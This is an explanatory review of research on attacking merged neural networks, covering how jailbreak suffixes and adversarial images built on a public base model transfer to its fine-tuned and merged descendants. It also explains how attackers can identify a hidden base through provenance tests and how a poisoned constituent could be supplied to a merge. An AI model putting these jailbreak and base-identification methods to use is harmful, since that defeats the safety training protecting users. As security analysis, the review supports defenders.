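# Security of merged models against attackers who hold only the public base model

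## Fine-tuning, merging and attacks that transfer

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a network responds to an input. Suppose a company wants an assistant that can answer financial questions in Italian. It downloads three fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model whose weights Meta publishes, from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. One version is for Italian, one for finance and one for general use. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) lists three such models, Llama-3.1-8b-ITA, Fino1-8B and Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite, among twelve public descendants of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The company averages the three sets of weights and puts the result behind a chat window. An attacker has never seen the company's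 model but can download Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Does that make the assistant easier to attack, and does it help the attacker more than it would if the company had only fine-tuned the public model?

Two studies come close to testing this directly. *Merge Now, Regret Later* (Gangwal and Sharma, 2025) studies image classifiers, and *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies language models. The two papers use some of the same terms, especially "success", for rather different things.

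### From a base model to a merged one

A checkpoint is a saved set of weights. The base model is the public checkpoint from which all the fine-tuned models in a merge started. The company's base model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Researchers also call the base model the backbone or the pretrained model. "Pretrained" is slightly misleading because the base may already have had safety training. All six bases in Zhe and colleagues' experiments, for example, are chat or instruction-tuned models.

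Fine-tuning means training the base further on a smaller and more specific body of data, such as maths problems or Italian conversations. It usually changes each weight only slightly. Subtract the base's weights from the fine-tuned model's and what remains is the task vector, a list of how far fine-tuning moved every weight and in which direction. With $\theta_0$ for the weights of the base and $\theta_t$ for those of the model fine-tuned on task $t$,

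$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0.$$

After a single pass of plain gradient descent over the data, a task vector points in the direction that reduces the error on that task fastest, starting from the base model. With longer training, this holds only approximately. Crisostomi (2026) works this out in detail in *Model Merging*.

The fine-tuned models that go into a merge are its constituents. The simplest way to merge $T$ of them is weight averaging:

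$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t.$$

Task arithmetic adds up the task vectors instead, multiplies the sum by a number $\lambda$, the merging coefficient, and adds the result to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{TA}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_t.$$

A more general version gives each task vector its own coefficient. Changing the coefficients or the constituent models produces a different merged model. All the merged models that can be made from fine-tuned versions of one base form a merged family.

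A model with two weights and two constituents illustrates the formulas. Let the base be (10, 5). Fine-tuning it on one task produces constituent A, (14, 7), and fine-tuning it on another produces constituent B, (12, 1). The task vectors are (4, 2) for A and (2, −4) for B, and their sum is (6, −2).

| Model | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 5 |
| Constituent A | 14 | 7 |
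| Constituent B | 12 | 1 |
| Weight averaging | 13 | 4 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 16 | 3 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 13 | 4 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.3 | 11.8 | 4.4 |

Weight averaging is task arithmetic with λ fixed at $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of constituents. Each constituent is the base $\theta_0$ plus a task vector, so their average is the base plus $1/T$ of the summed task vectors. With two constituents, averaging therefore gives the same model as task arithmetic with λ = 0.5. Although the base does not appear in the averaging formula, both methods build on $\theta_0$, which the attacker already has.

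Fine-tuning raised the second weight in A and lowered it in B. Every merge in the table leaves it below its base value, so the merged models lose whatever A gained from raising it. Researchers call this interference, and most of the more elaborate merging methods are designed to reduce it.

TIES drops the smallest entries of each task vector. For each weight, it then compares the total upward change with the total downward change and averages only the changes in the larger direction. In the toy model (without the dropping step, and with λ = 1), it keeps B's −4 for the second weight and discards A's +2, which gives (13, 1). DARE deletes entries at random from each task vector and scales up the rest to keep the expected change to each weight the same. DELLA also deletes at random, but is more likely to delete small entries than large ones. Model Stock takes the plain average and moves it towards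 the base, and moves it further when the angle between the task vectors is wider. A's and B's task vectors are at right angles, so the rule returns the base.

AdaMerging keeps the form of task arithmetic but uses unlabelled examples to fit a separate coefficient for each task, or for each task in each layer. Representation surgery leaves the merged weights unchanged and adds a small module for each task, which shifts the merged model's internal features back towards those of the constituent model for that task. This is not strictly merging, because the modules must be trained, but it can be applied after any of the other methods, and Gangwal and Sharma test it that way.

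Their accuracy figures show how much the choice of merging method matters. On seven image-recognition tasks, the base model averaged 46%, and models fine-tuned separately for each task averaged 93%. Weight averaging reached 66%, task arithmetic 73%, and AdaMerging followed by representation surgery 86%. A merged classifier may therefore be much less accurate than the fine-tuned models it combines, which matters when interpreting the attack results.

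It may seem odd that averaging works at all. For two networks that started from different random weights it generally doesn't: the same function can sit in differently ordered hidden units, and the average then mixes units that have nothing to do with each other. A shared base keeps the units in correspondence. It also keeps the fine-tuned models close together, and Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, state a bound that shows why closeness helps. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (the error that training reduces) and $L$ limits how sharply it can curve, then

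$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \tfrac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2.$$

The penalty for averaging two models grows at most with the square of the distance between them, so merging is practical when they share a starting point. An outsider can also use that shared starting point to plan an attack. Models of different ancestry can be merged, but the networks must first be converted or aligned, so it is much easier for someone choosing from public models to stay within one family.

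### How common merging is

People merge models because merging needs neither the original training data nor much computation, as Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*. A merged model takes only as much computation to run as a single constituent, whereas an ensemble, which combines the answers of all the models, requires storing and running every one of them. Merging also takes the user little work. With MergeKit, a popular command-line tool, a user writes a short recipe that names the models and the method, and the tool matches up the weights by name and writes out the new model, as *LLMTailor* (2026) describes.

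Hugging Face hosted over 30,000 merged models in September 2025, according to Gangwal and Sharma. That is about 1.5% of the more than two million public models that Hugging Face (2026) reported for 2025. The figure is a year old and was probably too low even then, because unlabelled merges are hard to count. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of the models on the site name the model they came from. Merged models get more than their share of use, however. In the *Atlas* data, merged language models had on average 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by the downloads of their descendants.

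There are far more models that could be used in merges than there are merged models. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report, counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day over the first seven months of 2026. This count includes every kind of derivative, and the Qwen family has many base models, so only some of the derivatives could be merged together.

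Laboratories also merge models in their own training, though often for another purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open language models, describes two runs of the same mid-training stage (a late phase of pretraining on selected data) that differed only in their random seed. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the merge of the two beat the individual runs by 2.9 and 1.6 points on a group of maths benchmarks, and the developers kept it as the stage's final checkpoint. Early experiments on the 7-billion-parameter model showed no similar gain, and the developers kept a single run. Cohere's merge looks more like the Italian company's. *Command A* (2025) reports that the developers averaged models that were each expert in one domain, using weights they searched for by hand. They also tried task vectors, which added complexity without significant improvement.

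Work on merging has continued with *Trajectory Soup* (2026), which analyses averages of several checkpoints from each of several mid-training branches. But merging isn't universal. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) evaluates 22 merges of checkpoints from one training run and its continuations, but keeps an unmerged checkpoint as the main base model.

These in-house merges are often less exposed to attack. Their common ancestor may be a checkpoint that the laboratory never released, in which case an outsider has no base model to download. The exposed merges are those described at the start, which combine public descendants of a public model.

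### Attacks built on one model and used on another

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. For images, "slightly" has an exact meaning. Let $x$ be the original picture and $\tilde{x} = x + \delta$ the altered one. The attacker sets a budget $\epsilon$ and keeps every entry of $\delta$ within it,

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

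so that no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. The attack works if the model's top label for $\tilde{x}$ differs from its top label for $x$. With a small enough budget a person sees the same picture. Gangwal and Sharma have in mind a service that screens uploaded images for weapons or drugs, where a photograph of a gun still looks like a gun to anyone who opens it but gets past the filter.

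An attacker who has the model's weights, known as the white-box setting, can find a suitable $\delta$ mostly by using calculus to work out how changing each pixel would raise or lower the current label's score, then adjusting the pixels accordingly. The attacker can't do this calculation for a model that runs on somebody else's server. One alternative is to build the attack on a surrogate, which is a model the attacker can inspect. Trying the finished input on a different model is called a transfer attack. A base-only attacker is one whose only surrogate is the public base model.

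An input that fools one network often fools another that does the same job, even if the two have different architectures and training data. According to Gangwal and Sharma's summary of earlier work, the odds depend on how similar the architectures are, which attack is used, and how closely the models' decision boundaries align. A decision boundary is the surface in the space of possible inputs where a model switches from one label to another. A merged model usually has the same architecture as its base, so an attacker who holds the base already has a model with a matching architecture. The decision boundaries may align less closely, because fine-tuning is meant to move them and merging moves them again. Studies of single fine-tuned models have found that having the base does help an attacker, but whether merging increases or reduces that advantage can't be determined from the definitions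 alone.

Attacks on language models usually aim to overcome refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it should refuse. Unlike image perturbations, jailbreaks have no size limit $\epsilon$, so the prompt can be as long and strange as the attacker likes, provided it still contains the request. People write some jailbreaks by hand and find others through an automated search for a suffix, which is text added after the request to make a compliant answer more likely. Many such searches run on a model whose internals the attacker can read, so the choice of surrogate matters as it does for images. Zhe and colleagues look for a suffix that works across a whole merged family, without knowing which constituents or merging method the owner used.

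Jailbreaks may transfer from a base model to its fine-tuned descendants more readily than altered images do. To fool an image classifier, the attacker has to push an image across a decision boundary that fine-tuning for the task has usually moved. A jailbreak has to get past a language model's refusals, which often come from the base model's own safety training and which fine-tuning on maths or Italian isn't meant to change. This is only a guess based on how the models are trained, and fine-tuning can change refusals unintentionally.

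### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of attack inputs that succeed on one target. For classifiers Gangwal and Sharma count a success whenever the target's prediction changes:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{label}(\tilde{x}_i)\neq\text{label}(x_i)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. The true label does not enter. If the model had the picture wrong to begin with and the attack moves it to another wrong label, or even to the right one, that is a success as well. For an accurate model the distinction hardly matters. For merged ones it may. On a collection of texture photographs, the merged model that Gangwal and Sharma made by weight averaging was right only 51% of the time before anyone attacked it, so about half the pictures in the count could not have been turned from right to wrong.

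They also report a relative rate, which divides the success rate on the merged model by the success rate on the surrogate and averages over the merged models. If an attack changes the surrogate's answer on 60 pictures out of 100 and the merged model's on 57, the relative rate is 95%. An attack that changes 20 answers on the surrogate and 19 on the merged model also scores 95%, though it fails on 81 of the 100 pictures against the merged model. The ratio is therefore a fair measure of how much an attack weakens when transferred, but a poor measure of how vulnerable the merged model is. It can also exceed 100% if the surrogate is harder to attack than the merged model.

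Attack success means something different for language models. Zhe and colleagues send the target a set of prompts, each a harmful request with the attack added, and use a second language model to classify each answer as harmful or not. Their attack success rate is the share of answers classified as harmful, so the classifier's mistakes can raise or lower it. A 60% rate here is barely comparable to a 60% rate in the study that counts changed labels, because a changed label and a harmful answer are very different events.

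The transfer success rate extends the count to a family. Take a collection $\mathcal{F}$ of merged models, measure the attack success rate on each, and average:

$$\text{TSR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\text{ASR}(f).$$

The transfer success rate measures transfer only if the attacker did not build the attack on the models in $\mathcal{F}$. Because it is an average, it also hides differences between models. Rates of 90%, 60% and 30% on three merged models give a transfer success rate of 60%, and so do three rates of 60%, but a company running the model with the 90% rate is more exposed than the average suggests.

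## What the attacker has, and how they learn which base was used

An attacker who has downloaded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can fine-tune it, merge the fine-tuned models and practise an attack on models that resemble the Italian company's. They might also recognise one of the models the company merged on Hugging Face, or upload their own model and hope that the company merges it. Researchers have measured attacks from several of these positions, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which position the attacker was in.

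### Four levels of access

| Level | What the attacker can build an attack on | What the attacker doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Base only | The public base model | Any constituent, the merging method, the coefficients |
| (b) Base and relatives | The base, other fine-tuned versions of it, and merges of those | Any constituent, the merging method, the coefficients |
| (c) A constituent | One of the models in the merge, and usually the base | The other constituents, the merging method, the coefficients |
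| (d) Supplier | A constituent that the attacker trained and the owner merged | The other constituents, the merging method, the coefficients |

The base-only attacker needs to know very little. Gangwal and Sharma assume that this attacker knows the architecture and knows that the owner merged models, but the attack doesn't depend on the merging. The attacker would build the same input if the owner had only fine-tuned the base. Level (a) therefore allows the cleanest test of whether merging makes a model easier to attack than fine-tuning does, because a researcher can send the same inputs to both kinds of model.

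At level (b) the attacker also has other models fine-tuned from the same base as the target. They still don't know the owner's merging method or coefficients, but they can make their own merges using several methods and coefficients, and look for an input that works on all of those merges.

At level (c) the attacker holds one of the actual constituents, say the Italian model. Subtracting the base from it gives them one of the task vectors in the merge. They don't know what coefficient the owner gave that vector or what else the owner added. They may not even know that the model is a constituent, but if the owner chose from a dozen well-known public models, they have only those to guess from.

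The supplier at level (d) fine-tunes the base for a useful task, publishes the result and waits for the owner to include it in a merge. If that happens, the supplier has everything a level (c) attacker has, plus the chance to train harmful behaviour into the constituent, which is a separate danger from a transferred attack.

An attacker who knew all the constituent models, the merging method and the coefficients could compute the merged model, so they wouldn't need a surrogate. They also wouldn't need one if the owner published the merged model's weights.

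Attackers also differ in how much of the target's output they can see. In a transfer attack, the attacker needs the target's answer only to check whether the attack worked. An attacker who can send many queries can use the answers to improve the input step by step, and then needs no surrogate. Gangwal and Sharma tried one such attack, which changed the merged models' answers 85% of the time on average. An owner can make query-based attacks harder by limiting queries and returning only the final answer instead of scores, but neither step affects what the attacker can do offline with a downloaded base.

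### From the base to its relatives

Anyone at level (a) who has data and computing power can move to level (b). Zhe and colleagues trained their fine-tuned models with a single pass over public datasets of 8,000 to 80,000 examples. On eight Nvidia H100 data-centre processors, each run took about 45 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model and over 90 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning three of the smaller models would therefore take a little over two hours on a rented server. Merging them requires only addition and scaling, which an ordinary processor finishes almost instantly. An attacker with no server can download other people's fine-tuned versions instead.

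An owner should therefore assume that anyone who has the base can also get its relatives. The two levels of access still matter when interpreting results. If an attack built on the base alone defeats a merged model, the published base was enough, but a success by an attacker who practised on merges of the base's relatives doesn't show how much the base contributed.

An attack can succeed much more often when it is built on a merged surrogate instead of the public base model. When Zhe and colleagues built an older suffix search on Llama-2-7B-chat, it succeeded on 20.7% of attempts against merges from that family. When they built it on a merged surrogate, it succeeded on 34.0%. The second run also had a computing budget matched to that of the paper's own attack, so the surrogate may not account for the whole gain.

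Practising on merged models also makes it harder to compare them with fine-tuned ones. If an attacker adjusts a suffix until it works on merged models, and it then works less well on models that were only fine-tuned, merged models may be less secure, or the suffix may fit the kind of model it was adjusted on.

### What the two central studies assume

Gangwal and Sharma test levels (a) and (c), with an attacker who holds either the base or a constituent. In their experiments the constituent is always the one for the task under attack, which is presumably the most useful one to hold. An attacker with only the satellite-image constituent, for example, would be in a weaker position to attack a merged model's traffic-sign recognition.

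The attacker has no training data but does have some unlabelled pictures like those in the target task. The researchers split each test set in half, built attacks on one half and evaluated the merged models on the other. The base model is CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions and can sort pictures into named categories without further training. An attacker who has only the base can therefore use it as a surrogate for many tasks, but has to know or guess the categories. In a side experiment, the researchers gave the attacker a surrogate with a different architecture from the target's.

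The difference between the two levels can be very large. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, its relative success rate averaged 0.14% with the base model as the surrogate and 80.55% with the constituent model.

Zhe and colleagues' attack is at level (b) because it uses fine-tuned versions of the base, which the researchers let the attacker "collect or construct". The rest of their description sounds like level (a), since the attacker knows the base but none of the ingredients or settings of the merge. In each experiment, they merged two of five fine-tuned models to make the target and the other three to make the surrogate, and they repeated this for all ten possible target pairs.

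The tests treated the merging method as unknown. The researchers made every surrogate with task arithmetic but made the targets with six different methods. The attacker had more information about the constituents, because the same team trained the surrogate's and the target's with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. A real attacker wouldn't know this recipe. Two of the five datasets were for coding and two for general instructions, so the surrogate often had a constituent much like one of the target's. The attack still worked well on targets that combined summarisation and dialogue, which none of the surrogates had trained on, but the training recipe was the same.

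The paper includes base-only measurements in its comparison with ten existing attacks. Six of these attacks use the base as their surrogate, and three others, such as translating the request into another language, need no surrogate. The tenth is an ensemble attack. According to the paper's settings, the researchers built it on Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna, a chat model derived from Llama 2. Against merges of Qwen or Gemma, the ensemble attack therefore used neither the base nor a related model, so its low scores there aren't evidence about base-only attackers.

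The makers of the six base models had already trained them for safety, although the paper calls them pretrained. They used example answers first, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Before any attack, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests in the test.

Zhe and colleagues argue that merging exposes weaknesses in the pretrained model that safety training had suppressed but not removed. But their base models had also gone through safety training, so a weakness shared by a whole merged family could equally come from a flaw in that training. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare families that had the same pretraining but different safety training.

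The choice of checkpoint also matters to the attacker. Meta publishes both Llama-3.1-8B, which has no chat training, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An attacker who practises on Llama-3.1-8B meets few trained refusals, and so learns little about getting past the refusals of a merge built from the Instruct version.

### Reading the base off the label

Both studies give the attacker the name of the base. In practice the attacker has to find it out, but can often just read it. On Hugging Face, a publisher can name a model's parent on its model card, the page that describes it. MergeKit drafts a card for each merge that lists the models and the recipe. Most models on the site don't name their parent, but the model's own name may help. Six of the seven merges in *Stemma*'s set of 56 public models (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) have the base's family in their names, as in Llama3.1-8B-ExtraMix and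 StockQwen-2.5-7B. The name Falcon3-Jessi-v0.4-7B-Slerp also appears to include the merging method, spherical linear interpolation. The researchers favoured well-documented models, so the share is probably lower among merges in general.

A company that offers its merged model only through a chat interface needn't publish a model card, but it may still have to name the model family. The Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who offers a product containing the model or a derivative to display "Built with Llama", which reveals the family but not the version or size. Anyone who distributes a model derived from it must also put "Llama" at the start of that model's name. Many Qwen models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such requirement.

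The text that software wraps around each conversation is another clue. Zhang and colleagues show that the standard template for Qwen2.5's instruct models opens with a line naming the model as Qwen and its maker as Alibaba Cloud, unless the developer supplies other instructions. If the developer leaves that line in place, the assistant may say it is Qwen when a user asks what it is. This is weak evidence, because a model trained on another model's outputs sometimes gives the other model's name.

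### Testing for the base with queries

If nothing reveals which base was used, the attacker can test for it. Provenance tests check whether one model descends from another. Researchers developed them mainly to help model owners enforce their licences. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives the example of a startup that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have trained its own from scratch. An attacker can use the same tests, since they only need to query the suspect model.

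The method of Nikolić and colleagues rests on the observation that a fine-tuned model tends to continue a text as its parent would. The tester sends short random prompts to the target $g$ and to a candidate parent $f$, choosing prompts with no obvious continuation, and compares the first token (a word or piece of a word) that each model produces. With $T$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the agreement is

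$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j)=g(x_j)\big].$$

No fixed value of $\mu$ proves descent, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. The tester therefore computes $\mu$ for every candidate parent and for control models known not to be the parent. If one candidate's score exceeds every other score by more than chance would explain, the tester identifies that candidate as the parent.

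Suppose the best candidate agrees with the target on 45% of 1,000 prompts and the runner-up on 38%. If the two were equally close to the target, a lead that large would occur less than once in a thousand tries. With only 100 prompts, it would occur about one time in six, so the test would not identify a parent.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents the method named were correct, and it found the parent of 80–90% of the derived models. They got similar accuracy with about 500 prompts by choosing those on which the candidates disagreed most. But the largest models had only 4 billion parameters, and the paper is mainly about fine-tuning, so these figures don't directly apply to a merge of 8-billion-parameter models.

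Chat formatting is a more practical obstacle, because an attacker normally can't switch it off in somebody else's service. Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on their own collection, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a related pair of models scores higher than an unrelated pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.988 when every model received plain text. It fell to 0.461 when the source model was a raw pretrained one and most of the suspects received their usual chat format. With chat models as sources, it was 0.722.

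Stemma, the test Zhang and colleagues propose, gets around this by comparing answers to multiple-choice questions instead of wording. The tester asks the suspected base 3,000 exam questions, four times each, rotating the options so that every option appears once under each letter. They keep the questions on which the base settles on the same wrong answer and an unrelated model seldom does, because an unusual shared mistake is better evidence than a correct answer that any good model might give. They then ask the target the best 40 questions, again in all four rotations, and count how often it makes the base's mistake.

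In one example from the paper, selecting the questions made it easier to tell a related model from an unrelated one. On 40 randomly chosen questions, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer as its parent, Qwen-2.5-7B, on 32, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched Qwen-2.5-7B on 21. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

To choose the questions, the attacker needs the base's internal scores for each answer, which anyone who has downloaded the base can compute. The target only has to return text. Choosing the questions took about four and a half minutes on the researchers' hardware, and questioning the target took 38 seconds.

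Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma reached an AUC of 0.967. At a threshold where it wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8% of related ones. These figures pool merges with fine-tuned, compressed and distilled models, and merges make up only an eighth of the collection. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the system prompts and sampling settings of seven instruct models, and Stemma detected 93.5% of related pairs. However, those models were the makers' own releases, which should be easier to trace than merges.

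A positive result also identifies a lineage, not a particular checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues put Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one group, so an attacker may still have to try both. Neither team tested a provider who was trying to hide which base it used, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a provider could deliberately change a model's answers to this kind of public exam question.

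Picking the wrong base is less serious for an attacker than for a licensor, whose false accusation may lead to a lawsuit. The attacker loses only some computing time and can try the next candidate. A suffix that works is also a hint that the attacker guessed the model family correctly, because Zhe and colleagues found that their suffixes transferred much less well to merges from other families.

### Four attackers and an image moderation service

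The tests above are for language models. For classifiers, Zhang and colleagues describe older methods that pick inputs close to the source model's decision boundaries and check whether the suspect model gives them the same labels. An attacker could use these methods on an image service, or start by trying the few public image models that people fine-tune most.

In a service like the one Gangwal and Sharma describe, the owner downloads and merges three models that detect guns, drugs and gore, all fine-tuned from one public base. A user uploads a picture and learns whether the service has allowed or blocked it. An attacker wants to post a photograph of a gun.

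An attacker who has only the base model can alter the photograph until the base stops labelling it as a gun, and then upload it. They have nothing closer to the target to test on, so the upload is their first test against the target itself. They can keep uploading other versions, but each blocked upload leaves a record for the owner.

An attacker who has models related to the target can test attacks on them privately, so most failed attempts never reach the target. For example, they could collect pictures of guns, drugs and gore, train three detectors from the base, merge them in several ways as surrogates for the target, and upload a photograph only if it gets past every merge. Neither central study measures how well this works for images. Gangwal and Sharma didn't build attacks on surrogate merges, and Zhe and colleagues studied only language models.

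An attacker who works out which public gun detector the owner used can build the attack on that detector. With Gangwal and Sharma's strongest transfer attack, the constituent model for the task was a better surrogate than the base model on all seven tasks. A constituent for a different task, such as a drug detector, would presumably help less in attacking gun detection.

In Gangwal and Sharma's illustration, the attacker trains and publishes the gun detector, the owner merges it, and the attacker builds the altered photograph using the copy they kept. The detector probably has to be accurate for anyone to choose it. It can also be sound, in which case checking it for planted behaviour would find nothing wrong. The attacker has no guarantee that the owner used it, and may find out only when an attack works.

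For all four attackers, the studies' success rates may overstate how often a picture gets through. If the gun detector answers only "gun" or "no gun", changing the answer is enough to get past it. But if it distinguishes pistols from rifles, an altered picture of a pistol that it labels as a rifle would count as a success under Gangwal and Sharma's definition, even though the service would still block the picture.

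## What a single fine-tuned model inherits from its base

If the owner of the image filter had fine-tuned one public model instead of merging three, an attacker who held the base might still have got the photograph through. To show that merging makes a model easier to attack, researchers first need to know how often attacks built on a base model work against models that are only fine-tuned from it.

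Two studies tested many models, one using image classifiers and the other chat models, and both found that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their base. But attackers' success rates vary greatly with the attack, and for image classifiers they also depend on how much of the base the owner retrained.

### Image classifiers

Yuanhao Ban and Yinpeng Dong proposed pre-trained adversarial perturbations in 2022. The attacker uses a public pretrained model to compute a small pattern and adds it to images, without knowing what task others will later fine-tune the model for. Their method, L4A, targets the model's early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and textures and tend to change least during fine-tuning.

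Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 classifiers from 21 public bases. These bases had learned from pictures without human labels, for example by colouring in grey photographs. Each base turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and has no categories. To make a classifier, a developer adds layers on top that turn the representation into a label.

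The researchers fine-tuned in four ways, training either all the weights or only the new layers, and adding either one new layer or three. They used four datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures of everyday objects and animals, and two photo collections, one of pet breeds and one of flowers. They then took each classifier in turn as the target and used the others from the same base as surrogates, which gave about 20,000 comparisons.

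They also built attacks that use only the base model. Their "backbone attack" alters an image, within a per-pixel limit, to move the base's representation of it as far as possible from that of the original. Unlike Gangwal and Sharma's attacker, an attacker using this method doesn't need to know the target's categories.

Many of the targets were close to a best case for this attacker. If the owner trains only the new layers, the finished classifier contains the public base unchanged. The attacker can then compute exactly what the new layers will receive, and only has to change it enough to alter the label. If the owner trains all the weights, the representation changes too. Attacks built on other fine-tuned classifiers became much weaker against these targets. But according to Arakelyan and colleagues, the backbone attack remained highly effective whichever way the owner trained the target.

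Arakelyan and colleagues report that the backbone attack beat a query-based attack and came close to an attack with full access to the target. The paper shows these gaps in plots but doesn't list the three attacks' success rates side by side. The query-based attack was a weak comparison because it got only ten queries per image, while Arakelyan and colleagues say such attacks usually use 1,000 to 100,000. Access to the base model therefore helped more than ten queries per image did, but an attacker who can send thousands might do better without the base.

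The paper reports average success rates for each base and dataset. They range from 48% to 90% on CIFAR-10, 64% to 99% on CIFAR-100, 25% to 50% on the flowers dataset and 44% to 50% on the pets dataset. The paper counts any answer that differs from the true label as a success, so these rates can include pictures that the target got wrong even without the attack.

This matters most for the highest figures. Five of the base models were pretrained to colour greyscale photographs, and the classifiers fine-tuned from them account for every rate above 64% on CIFAR-10 and above 86% on CIFAR-100. Under attack, these classifiers were wrong almost exactly as often as random guessing would be, which is 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100. Either the attacks reduced them to guessing or they were poor classifiers to begin with, and we can't tell which from the averages.

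In another experiment, Arakelyan and colleagues tested which helps an attacker more, having the base's weights or knowing how the owner fine-tuned them. They trained pairs of classifiers from one base with the same recipe except for the batch size (the number of examples in each training step), and used one of each pair to attack the other. On average, the backbone attack did at least as well as these attacks. They conclude that having the base is as useful as knowing everything about the fine-tuning. But both classifiers in each pair came from the same base, so the attacker who knew the recipe also had the base. The experiment therefore compares an attack on the base's representation with an attack on the labels of a classifier trained almost identically to the target.

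### Chat models

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models in *One Leak Away*. Yu Zhe, who led the later study of merged models, also co-wrote this paper, so the two main sources on language models aren't independent.

The researchers took eight public chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters that already had safety training. They fine-tuned each model separately on each of five datasets, two of general instructions, two of coding and one of school mathematics, which gave 40 target models. The attacker knew the base model but could not query the targets or see their answers. For the main test, the researchers used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of such requests, and had another language model judge the answers.

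The paper's transfer success rate counts only prompts that defeat both the base and the fine-tuned model, so it differs from a plain attack success rate on the fine-tuned model. Suppose an attack defeats the base on 40 requests out of 100, and 30 of those prompts also defeat the fine-tuned model. Another 5 prompts defeat only the fine-tuned model. The transfer success rate is 30%, although the attack success rate on the fine-tuned model is 35% and the fine-tuned model inherited three-quarters of the base's failures. A low transfer success rate may therefore mean that the attack rarely worked on the base.

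The table gives this rate for each base as a percentage, averaged over its five fine-tuned versions. The first two columns of figures are for GCG, a suffix search from which many later attacks derive. In the column where the researchers built the attack directly on the target, the surrogate and the target were the same model, so the figures are ordinary attack success rates.

| Base | Suffix search built on the target | Same search built on the base | Best of 12 base-only attacks | Tan and colleagues' attack, using the base and relatives | Translation, no base needed |
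|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 47.4 | 24.4 | 28.8 | 69.6 | 17.4 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 29.6 | 9.4 | 26.2 | 62.6 | 25.4 |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 34.8 | 12.4 | 36.8 | 75.8 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-7b-chat | 43.8 | 17.2 | 78.6 | 89.0 | 17.4 |
| Qwen-7b-chat | 48.4 | 17.8 | 53.8 | 71.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7b-Instruct | 59.0 | 30.0 | 65.6 | 86.2 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 65.0 | 24.4 | 42.6 | 67.2 | 14.2 |
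| Baichuan2-7b-Chat | 70.2 | 39.6 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 21.2 |
| Average | 49.8 | 21.9 | 50.4 | 75.9 | 17.1 |

The suffix search is only weak evidence that jailbreaks survive fine-tuning well. Its average success rate fell from 49.8% when the researchers built it on the target to 21.9% when they built it on the base. The stricter count explains some of the fall, since it leaves out prompts that defeat only the fine-tuned model. Even so, an attacker using this search would have gained little from the base. Translating the request into another language, which needs no surrogate, did better than the base-built search on the fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-13b-chat and marginally better on those of DeepSeek.

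Stronger base-only attacks succeeded much more often. The attacker can't know in advance which of the twelve will do best, but SCAV came first on six of the eight bases and averaged a 50.0% success rate. Results also differ so much between bases that a single figure for how much a fine-tuned chat model inherits would mean very little. The best base-only attack succeeded 78.6% of the time on the fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek and only 26.2% on those of Llama-2-13b-chat.

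The older suffix search that Zhe and colleagues built on Llama-2-7B-chat succeeded on 20.7% of attempts against merged models, close to the 24.4% here against fine-tuned versions of the same base. The papers count successes differently and use different fine-tuned models, so the small gap isn't evidence that merging protects a model.

Tan and colleagues' own attack uses the base's internal states to steer the search towards prompts that are likely to keep working after fine-tuning. It averaged 75.9%, but the attacker needs other fine-tuned versions of the base, as well as the base itself, to learn which prompts are likely to survive. In each test, the researchers supplied the four fine-tuned models that weren't the target. This attacker therefore has level (b) access.

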